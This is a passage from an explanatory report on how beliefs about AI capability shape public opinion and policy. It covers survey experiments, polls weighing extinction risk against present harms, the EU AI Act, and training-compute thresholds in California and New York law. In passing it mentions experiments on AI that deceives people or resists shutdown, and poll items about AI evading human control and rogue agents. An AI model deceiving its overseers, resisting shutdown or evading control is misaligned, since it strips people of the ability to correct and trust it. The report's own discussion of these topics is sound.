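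A translator who watches a model translate a contract doesn't have to trust an expert's forecast of when AI will be able to do it. The choice of policies also makes sense, since a tax or a regulation might save the translator's job, while redistribution would only make losing it easier to bear. But the video probably changed both what viewers believed AI can do and how threatened they felt. The statements by fictional politicians didn't change people's estimates of their own chance of losing a job, so a general argument and a demonstration may affect policy views for different reasons.

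Prior knowledge of technology may also affect how people respond to messages about AI. Heinrich and Witko's *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey experiment that included a message about AI replacing workers. The message increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology, according to the summary in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). Battiston's team looked for a similar difference and found no significant one.

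Messages that have nothing to do with AI's capability or jobs can also change support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, described AI's environmental impact as positive or negative to 2,142 Americans, and the positive description lowered support for regulation. Participants came to think better or worse of AI, and their policy views changed accordingly.

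An experiment registered in June 2026 may separate some of these effects. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people one of three short videos, about how technology can replace workers, how it can make workers more productive, or the Coase theorem, an unrelated idea in economics. Half the participants would also see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions, to test whether merely having AI in mind changes the answers. That effect could explain why even the optimistic politician raised support for regulating technology companies. The outcomes include an index of support for AI regulation. The registry lists no results yet.

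### People who know more about AI

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, people who knew more about what AI can already do were clearly more likely to support strict rules. Bryson Gillette grouped respondents by their scores on a quiz about AI's current abilities. In the survey, "superhuman" AI means superintelligence, a level above "expert-level" AI.

| Respondents who… | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
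|---|---|---|---|
| Expect companies to develop expert-level AI | 86% | 74% | 59% |
| Would never allow expert-level AI, or only once it is shown to be safe | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| See loss of control as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| See possible human extinction as a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| See curing diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

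High scorers expect AI to do both more good and more harm, and they are more cautious about building it. That fits the idea that people who understand what AI can do want more control over it.

People who know AI in other ways gave very different answers. Support for unrestricted development was highest among people who work in AI or machine learning, at 52%, followed by those who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, at 46%. It was 39% among both daily users and low scorers. Most of these people don't oppose regulation. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among AI workers, so some of them must have supported both approaches, which makes their answers hard to interpret.

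Heavy users and AI workers have reasons to favour AI that don't depend on how capable they think it is, since they enjoy it or it pays their salary. A quiz score comes closer to measuring how accurate people's beliefs are.

Education can't explain much of the gap in caution between high and low scorers, even though 53% of high scorers had a college education, compared with 22% of low scorers. For education alone to produce the 26-point difference in the second row of the table, the cautious view would have to be about 84 points more common among graduates than among everyone else. But the people who held that view had about the same education as adults overall.

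Age is a more serious problem. Almost half of the high scorers were 55 or older, over a third of the low scorers were under 35, and older people were more cautious about AI in general. Bryson Gillette doesn't compare high and low scorers of the same age.

Careless answers could also widen the gap. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading will do badly on the quiz and give scattered answers to everything else. That would explain the odd finding that low scorers were less likely to see curing diseases as a good reason to develop AI. Some of the quiz's questions were also about AI that deceives people or resists being shut down. People who already worry about AI are more likely to have read about those experiments, so their worry may have raised their scores, rather than their knowledge making them worry.

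*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides better evidence because it takes several of these differences into account. It reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Older, richer and better-educated people were more likely to agree that AI requires regulation. With age, income and education held constant, people who knew more about AI were also more likely to agree, as were people who saw it as a high risk. Education or age alone is therefore unlikely to explain the link between knowledge and support for regulation, and the link isn't limited to Americans. It is still a correlation, and knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily mean thinking it more capable, since some of that knowledge may be about its failures.

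Comparisons between the parties need to account for occupation as well as education. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that differences in AI use between Republicans and Democrats mostly disappear after adjusting for both. The exception was the perceived risk of losing a job to AI, on which the parties didn't differ through 2025 but were 4.2 points apart by early 2026.

### Trust and attitudes

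People's general attitude to AI predicts their policy views much more strongly than any of the experimental messages changed them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure was 83% among those who expected AI's impact to be very negative, and still 43% among those who expected it to be very positive. That 40-point gap is about six times the effect of Battiston's pessimistic statement, although some of it surely comes from other differences between optimists and pessimists.

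Trust in government is a less consistent predictor. Bullock and colleagues used a 2023 survey of Americans to study support for soft measures, such as slowing AI development, and strong ones, such as banning advanced systems. People who trusted the government more or saw more risk in AI were more supportive of both. Those who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less supportive of restrictions. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, neither trust in government, trust in technology firms, nor political ideology predicted whether people thought AI requires regulation.

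The wording of the questions may explain the conflict. Someone can believe that AI needs rules but doubt that the present government would write good ones. That person would agree with Lundgren and Tallberg's general statement and still hesitate over a ban that officials would have to enforce. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and the earlier one didn't cover six of Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries.

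Perceived risk predicted support for regulation in both studies. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. People chose a proposal that put safety before innovation 12 points more often than one that did the reverse, and this preference was strongest among those who found AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. A person can find AI risky because it is powerful or because it is unreliable. Both beliefs lead to support for regulation, but they are opposite beliefs about capability. This is one reason why how capable people think AI is may not predict well what laws they want.

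The same belief about AI's capability can also push people toward opposite policies, depending on whom they trust. Two people might both become convinced that AI will do most office work within five years. One distrusts AI companies and now wants strict licences for them. The other fears what officials could do with such a system and now wants the government kept out of the industry. If these shifts are equal in size, the average doesn't change, and an experiment that reports only averages would find no effect. Menon and Zhang's result could hide some opposing shifts like these, but probably not much, because beliefs changed so little.

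Distrust of the companies seems to be the more common kind in the United States. Millman (2026) reports in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* that distrust of big technology companies crosses party lines. In Navigator Research's October poll, Americans most trusted independent experts outside the government and the industry to regulate AI. If distrust of the companies is widespread, believing that AI is more powerful should on balance raise support for rules, especially rules that neither politicians nor companies control.

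### Four groups with similar forecasts and different policies

Economists and the public agree about AI but want different policies. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, where rapid progress means that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They also forecast the US economy and judged six policies.

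The groups had similar expectations for AI itself. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%. All four groups expected annual economic growth of about 2.5% up to 2030. The table shows each group's median forecasts for the late 2040s and its level of support for five of the policies.

| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
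|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual growth | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Expected growth if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Support retraining for displaced workers | 72% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| Support more generous unemployment insurance | 62% | 56% | 63% | 64% |
| Support a universal basic income | 37% | 35% | 40% | 48% |
| Support a tax on heavy AI electricity use | 31% | 42% | 45% | 55% |
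| Support a federal job guarantee | 14% | 35% | 29% | 57% |

The largest disagreement is over the job guarantee, which would offer every adult who wants one a federal job at $15 an hour or more. The public was 43 points more supportive than the economists, and a four-point difference in their estimates of the chance of rapid progress can't account for that. The economists forecast that the guarantee would raise the share of adults in the labour force more than any of the other policies, but they still rejected it, so they must have weighed other drawbacks. Many economists wrote that the basic income, $1,000 a month paid for by a 15% sales tax, would discourage people from working and that the tax would slow the economy.

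What people want from government seems to depend more on their views about the economy and the role of government than on their views about AI. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, also suggests this. The politicians mostly thought that technology complements workers, and they favoured long-term policies. The citizens were more likely to think that it replaces workers, and their policy preferences differed accordingly.

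Economists and AI specialists may differ on policy partly because they expect different consequences from AI. If AI progress is rapid, the median AI specialist expects 8% unemployment in 2050 and the median economist expects 6%. The specialists were more than twice as likely as the economists to support the job guarantee. But support for a basic income, the policy people most often propose for a world without enough jobs, was almost equally low in both groups, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

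Among economists, too, differences over AI's progress explain little of the disagreement about growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Suppose that they all agreed that growth to 2030 would be 3.3% a year with rapid progress, which is the median forecast, and 2.5% without it. The difference between the 6.7% economist and the 20% economist would then be

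(0.20 − 0.067) × (3.3 − 2.5) ≈ 0.1

or a tenth of a percentage point of annual growth. Their actual views of what would happen under rapid progress were much further apart, with growth anywhere from about 1.2% to 6.4% once Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts. The team's own, more careful analysis of the variation also finds that economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

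This doesn't prove that capability beliefs are irrelevant to policy, because respondents gave only one view of each policy, not tied to any scenario. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance and opposes a basic income might support one if they thought the chance was 90%. Some respondents wrote that a basic income would become inevitable if AI progressed rapidly, and several economists doubted that retraining could keep up with automation in that case. The sample may also be unrepresentative. Only about 2.5% of the experts Karger's team invited ended up in it, and the members of the public agreed to a survey that took about eight hours on average, for $30 or $40. People willing to do that may have thought harder about these policies than most voters will.

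## Does concern about future AI crowd out concern about present harms?

Beliefs about how capable AI will become can also affect politics by changing which of its dangers people discuss. Many researchers who study biased software, fraud, surveillance and job losses argue that talk of extremely powerful AI draws attention away from these existing problems. If they are right, exaggerated beliefs about AI do damage even without leading to bad laws, because they keep governments from passing laws that would help.

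### The argument since 2023

The argument became prominent in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper replied within days that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored real ones, such as companies exploiting workers and taking people's data. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* complained that such warnings let company executives dominate the debate about regulation.

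The crowding-out argument works only if people believe the warnings about future AI, worrying about extinction leaves voters less concerned about harms such as a program that rejects job applicants unfairly, and lawmakers follow voters' attention. Even then, the shift is a mistake only if the neglected harms are more pressing than the future danger. Someone who agrees with the median AI safety specialist, who put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25%, will want attention to move. That is why some critics attack the warnings themselves. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticises each step in the argument that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence, and that the superintelligence's goals would lead it to kill people.

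*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses another version of the argument, in which talk of extinction creates hype that increases investment in AI and so distracts people from the harms AI causes today. The paper argues that the causation may run the other way, since ChatGPT could have attracted the investment, which then gave people more reason to worry about extinction. It gives more weight to the role of technology executives, who could well distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves, though they can do this without mentioning extinction. The paper also notes that OpenAI's restrictive agreements seem designed to limit discussion of every kind of harm, which a company would have little reason to do if it wanted the public to talk about extinction instead of bias.

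Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a different and stronger case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms and hospitals change slowly however capable the models are. They also expect people to stay in control throughout. If so, they argue, entrenched bias, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than a superintelligence that escapes control.

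Narayanan and Kapoor add that policies designed for superintelligence would make the other problems worse. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power in them and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves. They prefer resilience, meaning measures that help a society absorb many kinds of shock.

This is a conflict between policies, so it could exist even if every voter cared equally about present and future harms. The argument for it depends more on forecasts of how fast people will adopt AI than of what AI will be able to do. The mathematical proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute that argument, and the best models' failure to meet Epoch AI's standard for an office employee fits it well.

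Claude Mythos Preview fits it less well, because an attacker can exploit a flaw in Linux without waiting decades for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise. But Anthropic's response to that model suggests that the two kinds of policy can work together. The company restricted access and used the delay to help software developers repair their products, which is a good example of resilience.

### Do people believe the warnings?

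By the autumn of 2026, most Americans took warnings about future AI seriously. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In a September poll of more than 2,000 adults for Politico, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain that it could (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Only 26% shared the view of some critics that AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt.

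Both polls followed weeks of alarming news. An Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Both polls also asked what AI could do, and people can worry about something without expecting it to happen. Still, few people dismiss the warnings, so this part of the crowding-out argument is roughly right, at least in the United States.

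The evidence gives much less support to the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61% are now, while the share of conservatives barely changed (45% then, 44% now). If worry about extinction reduced concern about other harms, liberals should now care less than conservatives about AI's everyday damage.

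Evidence on political parties suggests that concern about future AI and concern about present harms go together. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it highly important that the government minimise AI's environmental harm. About three-quarters of Democrats also thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Democrats and liberals are not identical groups, but they overlap heavily.

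Concern about present harms has also grown across the whole population. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026, and the share who said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. These trends don't rule out crowding out, because concern about schools might have risen even faster if nobody had talked about extinction, a possibility that an experiment can test.

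### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this question in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or described its benefits. They then said how much various risks of AI concerned them.

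Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present ones. They worried more about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job loss, than about extinction. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, concern about current problems stayed high even after people had read dramatic warnings.

This is good evidence against distraction as a psychological effect. Concern about present harms started high, so it had room to fall. The sample was also large, with about 2,700 people in each quarter of it. Chance rarely produces a gap of more than three percentage points between two groups of that size on a yes-or-no question. The experiments could have missed a tiny distraction effect, but not one large enough to explain why a country neglects a whole class of problems.

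Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted a result that helps people who warn of extinction, and contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls that phrase obnoxious but takes it as a sign that any bias Hoes had worked against the finding. It argues that people should generally assume claims that one worry distracts from another are false.

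Participants in the experiments read a few headlines once, and years of coverage might affect them differently. The findings also may not extend to policymaking, because a person can be very concerned about many problems at once, whereas a legislative committee has limited time for hearings. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically take attention away from present ones.

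### Newsrooms, legislators and funders

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also counts Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says that questions about agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make already documented harms less visible.

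To find out whether this happens, one would have to measure the amount of attention that present harms get, not just their share. If a newspaper publishes A articles about AI in a year and a share s of them concern future dangers, the number about present harms is

(1 − s) × A

Suppose a news outlet publishes 100 articles about AI in one year, 20 about future dangers and 80 about present harms. The next year, half of its articles are about future dangers. If the total is still 100, the number about present harms has fallen from 80 to 50. If the total has grown to 160, the number is still 80. A larger share of coverage for future dangers therefore doesn't by itself show that they have crowded out present harms.

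Total news coverage of AI has probably grown a lot. The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026. Legislators' time is much harder to expand, because a parliament has limited sitting days and may employ only a few people who understand AI. Crowding out is therefore more plausible in a legislature than in a newspaper or a voter's mind. Grant-makers probably fall in between. A foundation with a fixed budget faces the same trade-off as a legislature, but warnings about extinction can also attract donors who would never have paid for research on bias.

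Policy also may not follow public concern closely. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing down for fear of giving China an advantage, and that 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles AI. Public concern doesn't always turn into pressure either. In the survey by Battiston's team, far fewer people signed a petition on AI than said they would. A change in public worry is therefore less likely to redirect policy, and we can infer little from Hoes and Gilardi's evidence about the public regarding lawmakers, who may respond more to executives and experts.

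Work on present harms can also reduce severe risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI may magnify other threats to humanity. A country where AI-made fakes have destroyed trust in official announcements would find it harder to respond to a pandemic, so a legislator who works on misinformation may also be reducing severe risks. The overlap is partial, though, because a rule that covers only the few most powerful models does nothing about a cheap program that screens job applicants.

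### What Americans put first

The AP-NORC poll comes closest to measuring what people want their government to do first. It surveyed 2,140 adults from a random panel on 24–28 September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Majorities also said this of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, as did about half of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China.

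So a danger that many people associate with the future ties for first place with a harm that many expect soon. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worried most about job losses, including losing his own job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*. But respondents could rate every goal as very important, so the poll doesn't show which one they would choose if the government could pursue only one.

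Quinnipiac did make respondents choose which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. The two options differ in who does the harm, not in when it happens, so the result doesn't show that people worry more about present harms than future ones. Misuse by people includes both today's voice-cloning fraud and a future engineered pandemic. Autonomous agents aren't purely a future concern either, because the poll followed warnings about rogue agents. Both options also mention harm to humanity, so neither describes a biased hiring program very well.

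Other polls also show that everyday worries, above all about work, persist alongside fear of catastrophe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. It also found concern about jobs and optimism about scientific advances. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a Gallup and Bentley University poll in which nearly 80% of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. In April, Balara (2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said that AI mostly hurts privacy and 13% that it helps. For job creation, 56% said it hurts and 21% that it helps.

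None of these polls asked people to rank extinction against bias, fraud or surveillance. Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about present harms is still the best evidence on how people compare these risks, and it predates the alarm of September 2026.

### How the wording changes the answer

Polls that ask people to choose between policies can give very different impressions of how much the public fears powerful AI. In its June survey of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute asked twice about the same temporary ban on more powerful AI systems, with a different alternative each time. The table compares the results with those of two September polls.

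| Poll | Choice | Share who would ban, pause or stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban or mandatory guardrails | 21% |
| Politico, from Landymore | Pausing development outright or continuing for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for the pace of development | 30% |

Voters' support for a ban on more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no rules to some rules. Most of the people who chose the ban in the first case were apparently rejecting an unregulated industry and would have accepted milder rules. Quinnipiac's results fit this, since 47% of its respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A newspaper could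 truthfully report either the 63% or the 21%, and the two figures would give readers opposite ideas of how frightened the country is.

Support for federal oversight was steadier. The institute asked about it in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of the most advanced models to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. Its highest figures came from statements that gave no opposing argument. In one, listed in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 84% of voters agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure that someone addresses it. The statement combines two claims, so voters who thought the risk was small but wanted Congress to look into it had no suitable answer. The figure is better evidence that few voters object to such work than that 84% consider it a high priority.

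The survey's wording may also show how a debate can leave out present harms even when people still care about them. The guardrails that 78% preferred to no regulation apply to the most advanced models and deal with "extreme risks", including bioweapons and AI that evades human control, but the description doesn't mention bias, fraud or surveillance. A politician could use the 78% to justify a law that ignores all three, although voters never said they cared less about them. Pollsters and campaigners can narrow the agenda this way even if Hoes and Gilardi are right about the public.

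### Do familiar harms crowd out severe ones?

The reverse claim is that familiar problems, such as misinformation and data centres' electricity use, take attention that catastrophic risks need. The argument about scarce time applies equally here, since a legislator who spends the year on electricity prices has less time for dangerous models. But Hoes and Gilardi's main conclusions concern distraction from present harms, and they can't simply be reversed, because a vivid threat and a familiar one may compete for attention differently.

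Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support for the claim. They argue that campaigns about extinction haven't mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and underestimate exponential growth. They say messages about nearer problems, such as jobs, relationships and mental health, raise concern about AI more. Campaigners who follow this advice will talk less about extinction, even if they fear it most, and severe risks could then lose attention. But the finding is about which messages work and doesn't show that one concern displaces another. It also dates from November 2025, and by the following September 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, so familiar harms hadn't stopped most people from worrying about severe ones.

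Data centres are the best place to look for crowding out, because they became a prominent issue in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 57% of voters preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI-specific rules. That fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet guardrails. The guardrails covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protections such as retraining, but none of them would lower electricity bills for people living nearby.

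So some voters who oppose a data centre seem to be partly opposing unregulated AI, and a local dispute may draw attention to AI's larger risks instead of hiding them. But the package was too broad to show which guardrail mattered, and some voters may have preferred the option that sounded like a compromise.

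## Which policies rested on a wrong estimate of what AI could do?

Voters' beliefs affect the law only through politicians and officials, who have their own beliefs about AI. A policy rests on a wrong estimate if the people who made it misjudged what AI could do and would otherwise have decided differently. Tests and later events can usually show whether they misjudged it. It is harder to know whether they would have decided differently, because politicians also listen to companies, compete with other countries and have convictions about the role of government, any of which could have led them to the same decision.

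### The EU AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed the AI Act. It treated AI as a collection of products, each built for a purpose, and sorted them by intended use. The Commission proposed banning a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and putting strict duties on high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chatbot makers would mostly have to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine.

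Regulating AI by its intended use works for a program that only ranks job applicants, but it works badly for a model that can also write software and give medical advice, because the model's maker doesn't know what customers will use it for. Suppose a recruitment firm with ten employees buys access to a language model to rank applicants. Under the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, the firm would probably have had to show that the system was accurate and fair, although it couldn't inspect the model. The company that trained the model might have had no duties.

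The drafters underestimated how general AI would become, though they had little evidence at the time. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier, could attempt many kinds of task, but its writing often became incoherent within a page.

Lawmakers noticed the gap before most of the public did. The Council, which represents the EU's national governments, adopted a version of the AI Act with duties for general-purpose systems on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so its officials must have started work on them earlier. The final Act, published in July 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Under the Act, a model is general-purpose if it shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. All makers of these models must document them, and makers of the most powerful ones must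 also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents.

Lobbying doesn't explain well why the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act lacked rules for general-purpose models, because companies had less reason to fight rules that nobody had proposed. Lobbying became important later. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were building such models. The three governments got only part of what they wanted, since the final duties are binding.

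Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It started with only 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but critics in Europe had also called its enforcement slow and under-resourced.

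The high-risk rules, which the Commission had proposed from the start, are the ones running late. In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament adopted amendments that postponed most of them to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. One reason is that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards companies would follow. The first standard came out in October 2026.

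The politicians who backed the delay also talked about simplification and competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to buy time. None of these reasons depends on what AI can do. Job applicants rejected by a biased program will wait longer for protection because of missing paperwork and worries about European industry.

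### Von der Leyen's forecast

Critics have since accused the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, of the opposite mistake. At the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023, she said she didn't know how soon machines would be able to reason, and that some people expected it within five years (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*). But in a budget speech in May 2025, she said that "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that the Commission now expected it in 2026.

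AI researchers asked the Commission what von der Leyen had based this remark on. After a long process, it disclosed that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. In an open letter, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the researchers called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and asked her to withdraw the remark and seek impartial evidence. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published the letter on 10 November 2025, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later it had more than 200 signatures.

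The scientists were right that a public body should check forecasts from Amodei, Altman and Huang before repeating them, since all three gain if governments expect rapid progress. But the forecast has held up better than their letter suggested. In 2026 AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and in November, as Williams reported, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The best models still fall short of a satisfactory employee on Epoch AI's office tasks, so whether AI has "approached human reasoning" depends on the kind of reasoning.

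Asking AI researchers instead might have given von der Leyen a worse answer. She had abandoned an estimate of around 2050, which is close to the researchers' 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence. In late 2024, they still expected AI to take until the 2050s to solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics. Officials need to allow for company leaders' motives and academics' record of underestimating AI, but there is no simple rule for how much to adjust for either.

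Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that such beliefs shaped the Commission's AI Continent plan, in which the Commission said it expected the next generation of models to bring a leap in capabilities. The speech can't have caused the plan, which came out a month earlier, in April 2025, but both could come from the same belief. The plan's main item was public support for very large data centres. The Commission also wanted those because Europe has far less computing power for AI than the United States or China. That gap would worry the Commission even if it expected slow progress, so rivalry explains the plan at least as well as the forecast does.

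### Rules that depend on training compute

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have decided which models need the strictest rules mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in the most powerful class. The threshold is ten times higher in California, New York and Illinois, at 10^26.

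The American threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report models above it to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which legislators amended in March 2026 to match California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

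These rules rest on the belief that more training compute makes a model more capable and therefore more dangerous. This is true for any one way of training. Compute is also convenient to regulate, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training but can test the model's abilities only afterwards. A high threshold also spares small companies. In the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the bill's author argues that companies above the threshold spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

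Outsiders disagreed about which models were above the training-compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates in October that a few were, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other big companies would soon follow. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that none was, and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above existing models. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so readers could not easily tell which was right.

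On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, many took considerably fewer, and the counts include reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training.

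Better training methods are the main reason a fixed line misses more models over time. If methods improve so that each year a company needs g times less compute to build an equally good model, the compute needed after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

where C₀ is what the model needs today. Say that g is 3, which is what one commenter in the LessWrong discussion guesses the new methods of 2026 are worth. A model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations now, three times California's line, would need 10^26 a year later and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after. By then a company could build it without reaching the American line, though it would still be above the European one.

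California's law, SB 53, may still cover Anthropic. A company counts as a large frontier developer if it has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue of more than $500 million. The same commenter points out that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than that. But the duty to publish a safety report when releasing a model applies only to models above the threshold, so Anthropic's reports on its other models are voluntary. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it argued that the law would make disclosure "mandatory, not optional".

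So lawmakers underestimated how capable a model below 10^26 operations would soon be. When Anthropic endorsed California's law, it called the threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. The Commission can change the EU's threshold, or put a model below it in the strictest class. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. Kaplan's figures are a clear reason to update them.

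Compute also matters for proposals to pause AI development by treaty, since inspectors would look for large training runs. backslashN worries that small, unmonitored clusters could soon train dangerous models. A commenter in the same thread replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and that the best models may still need a lot.

Kaplan's article discusses a possible substitute, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures the result of training rather than the resources used, so better training methods wouldn't let companies avoid the limits in the same way. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss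 leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would miss much of the recent progress.

### The incident that California's law didn't cover

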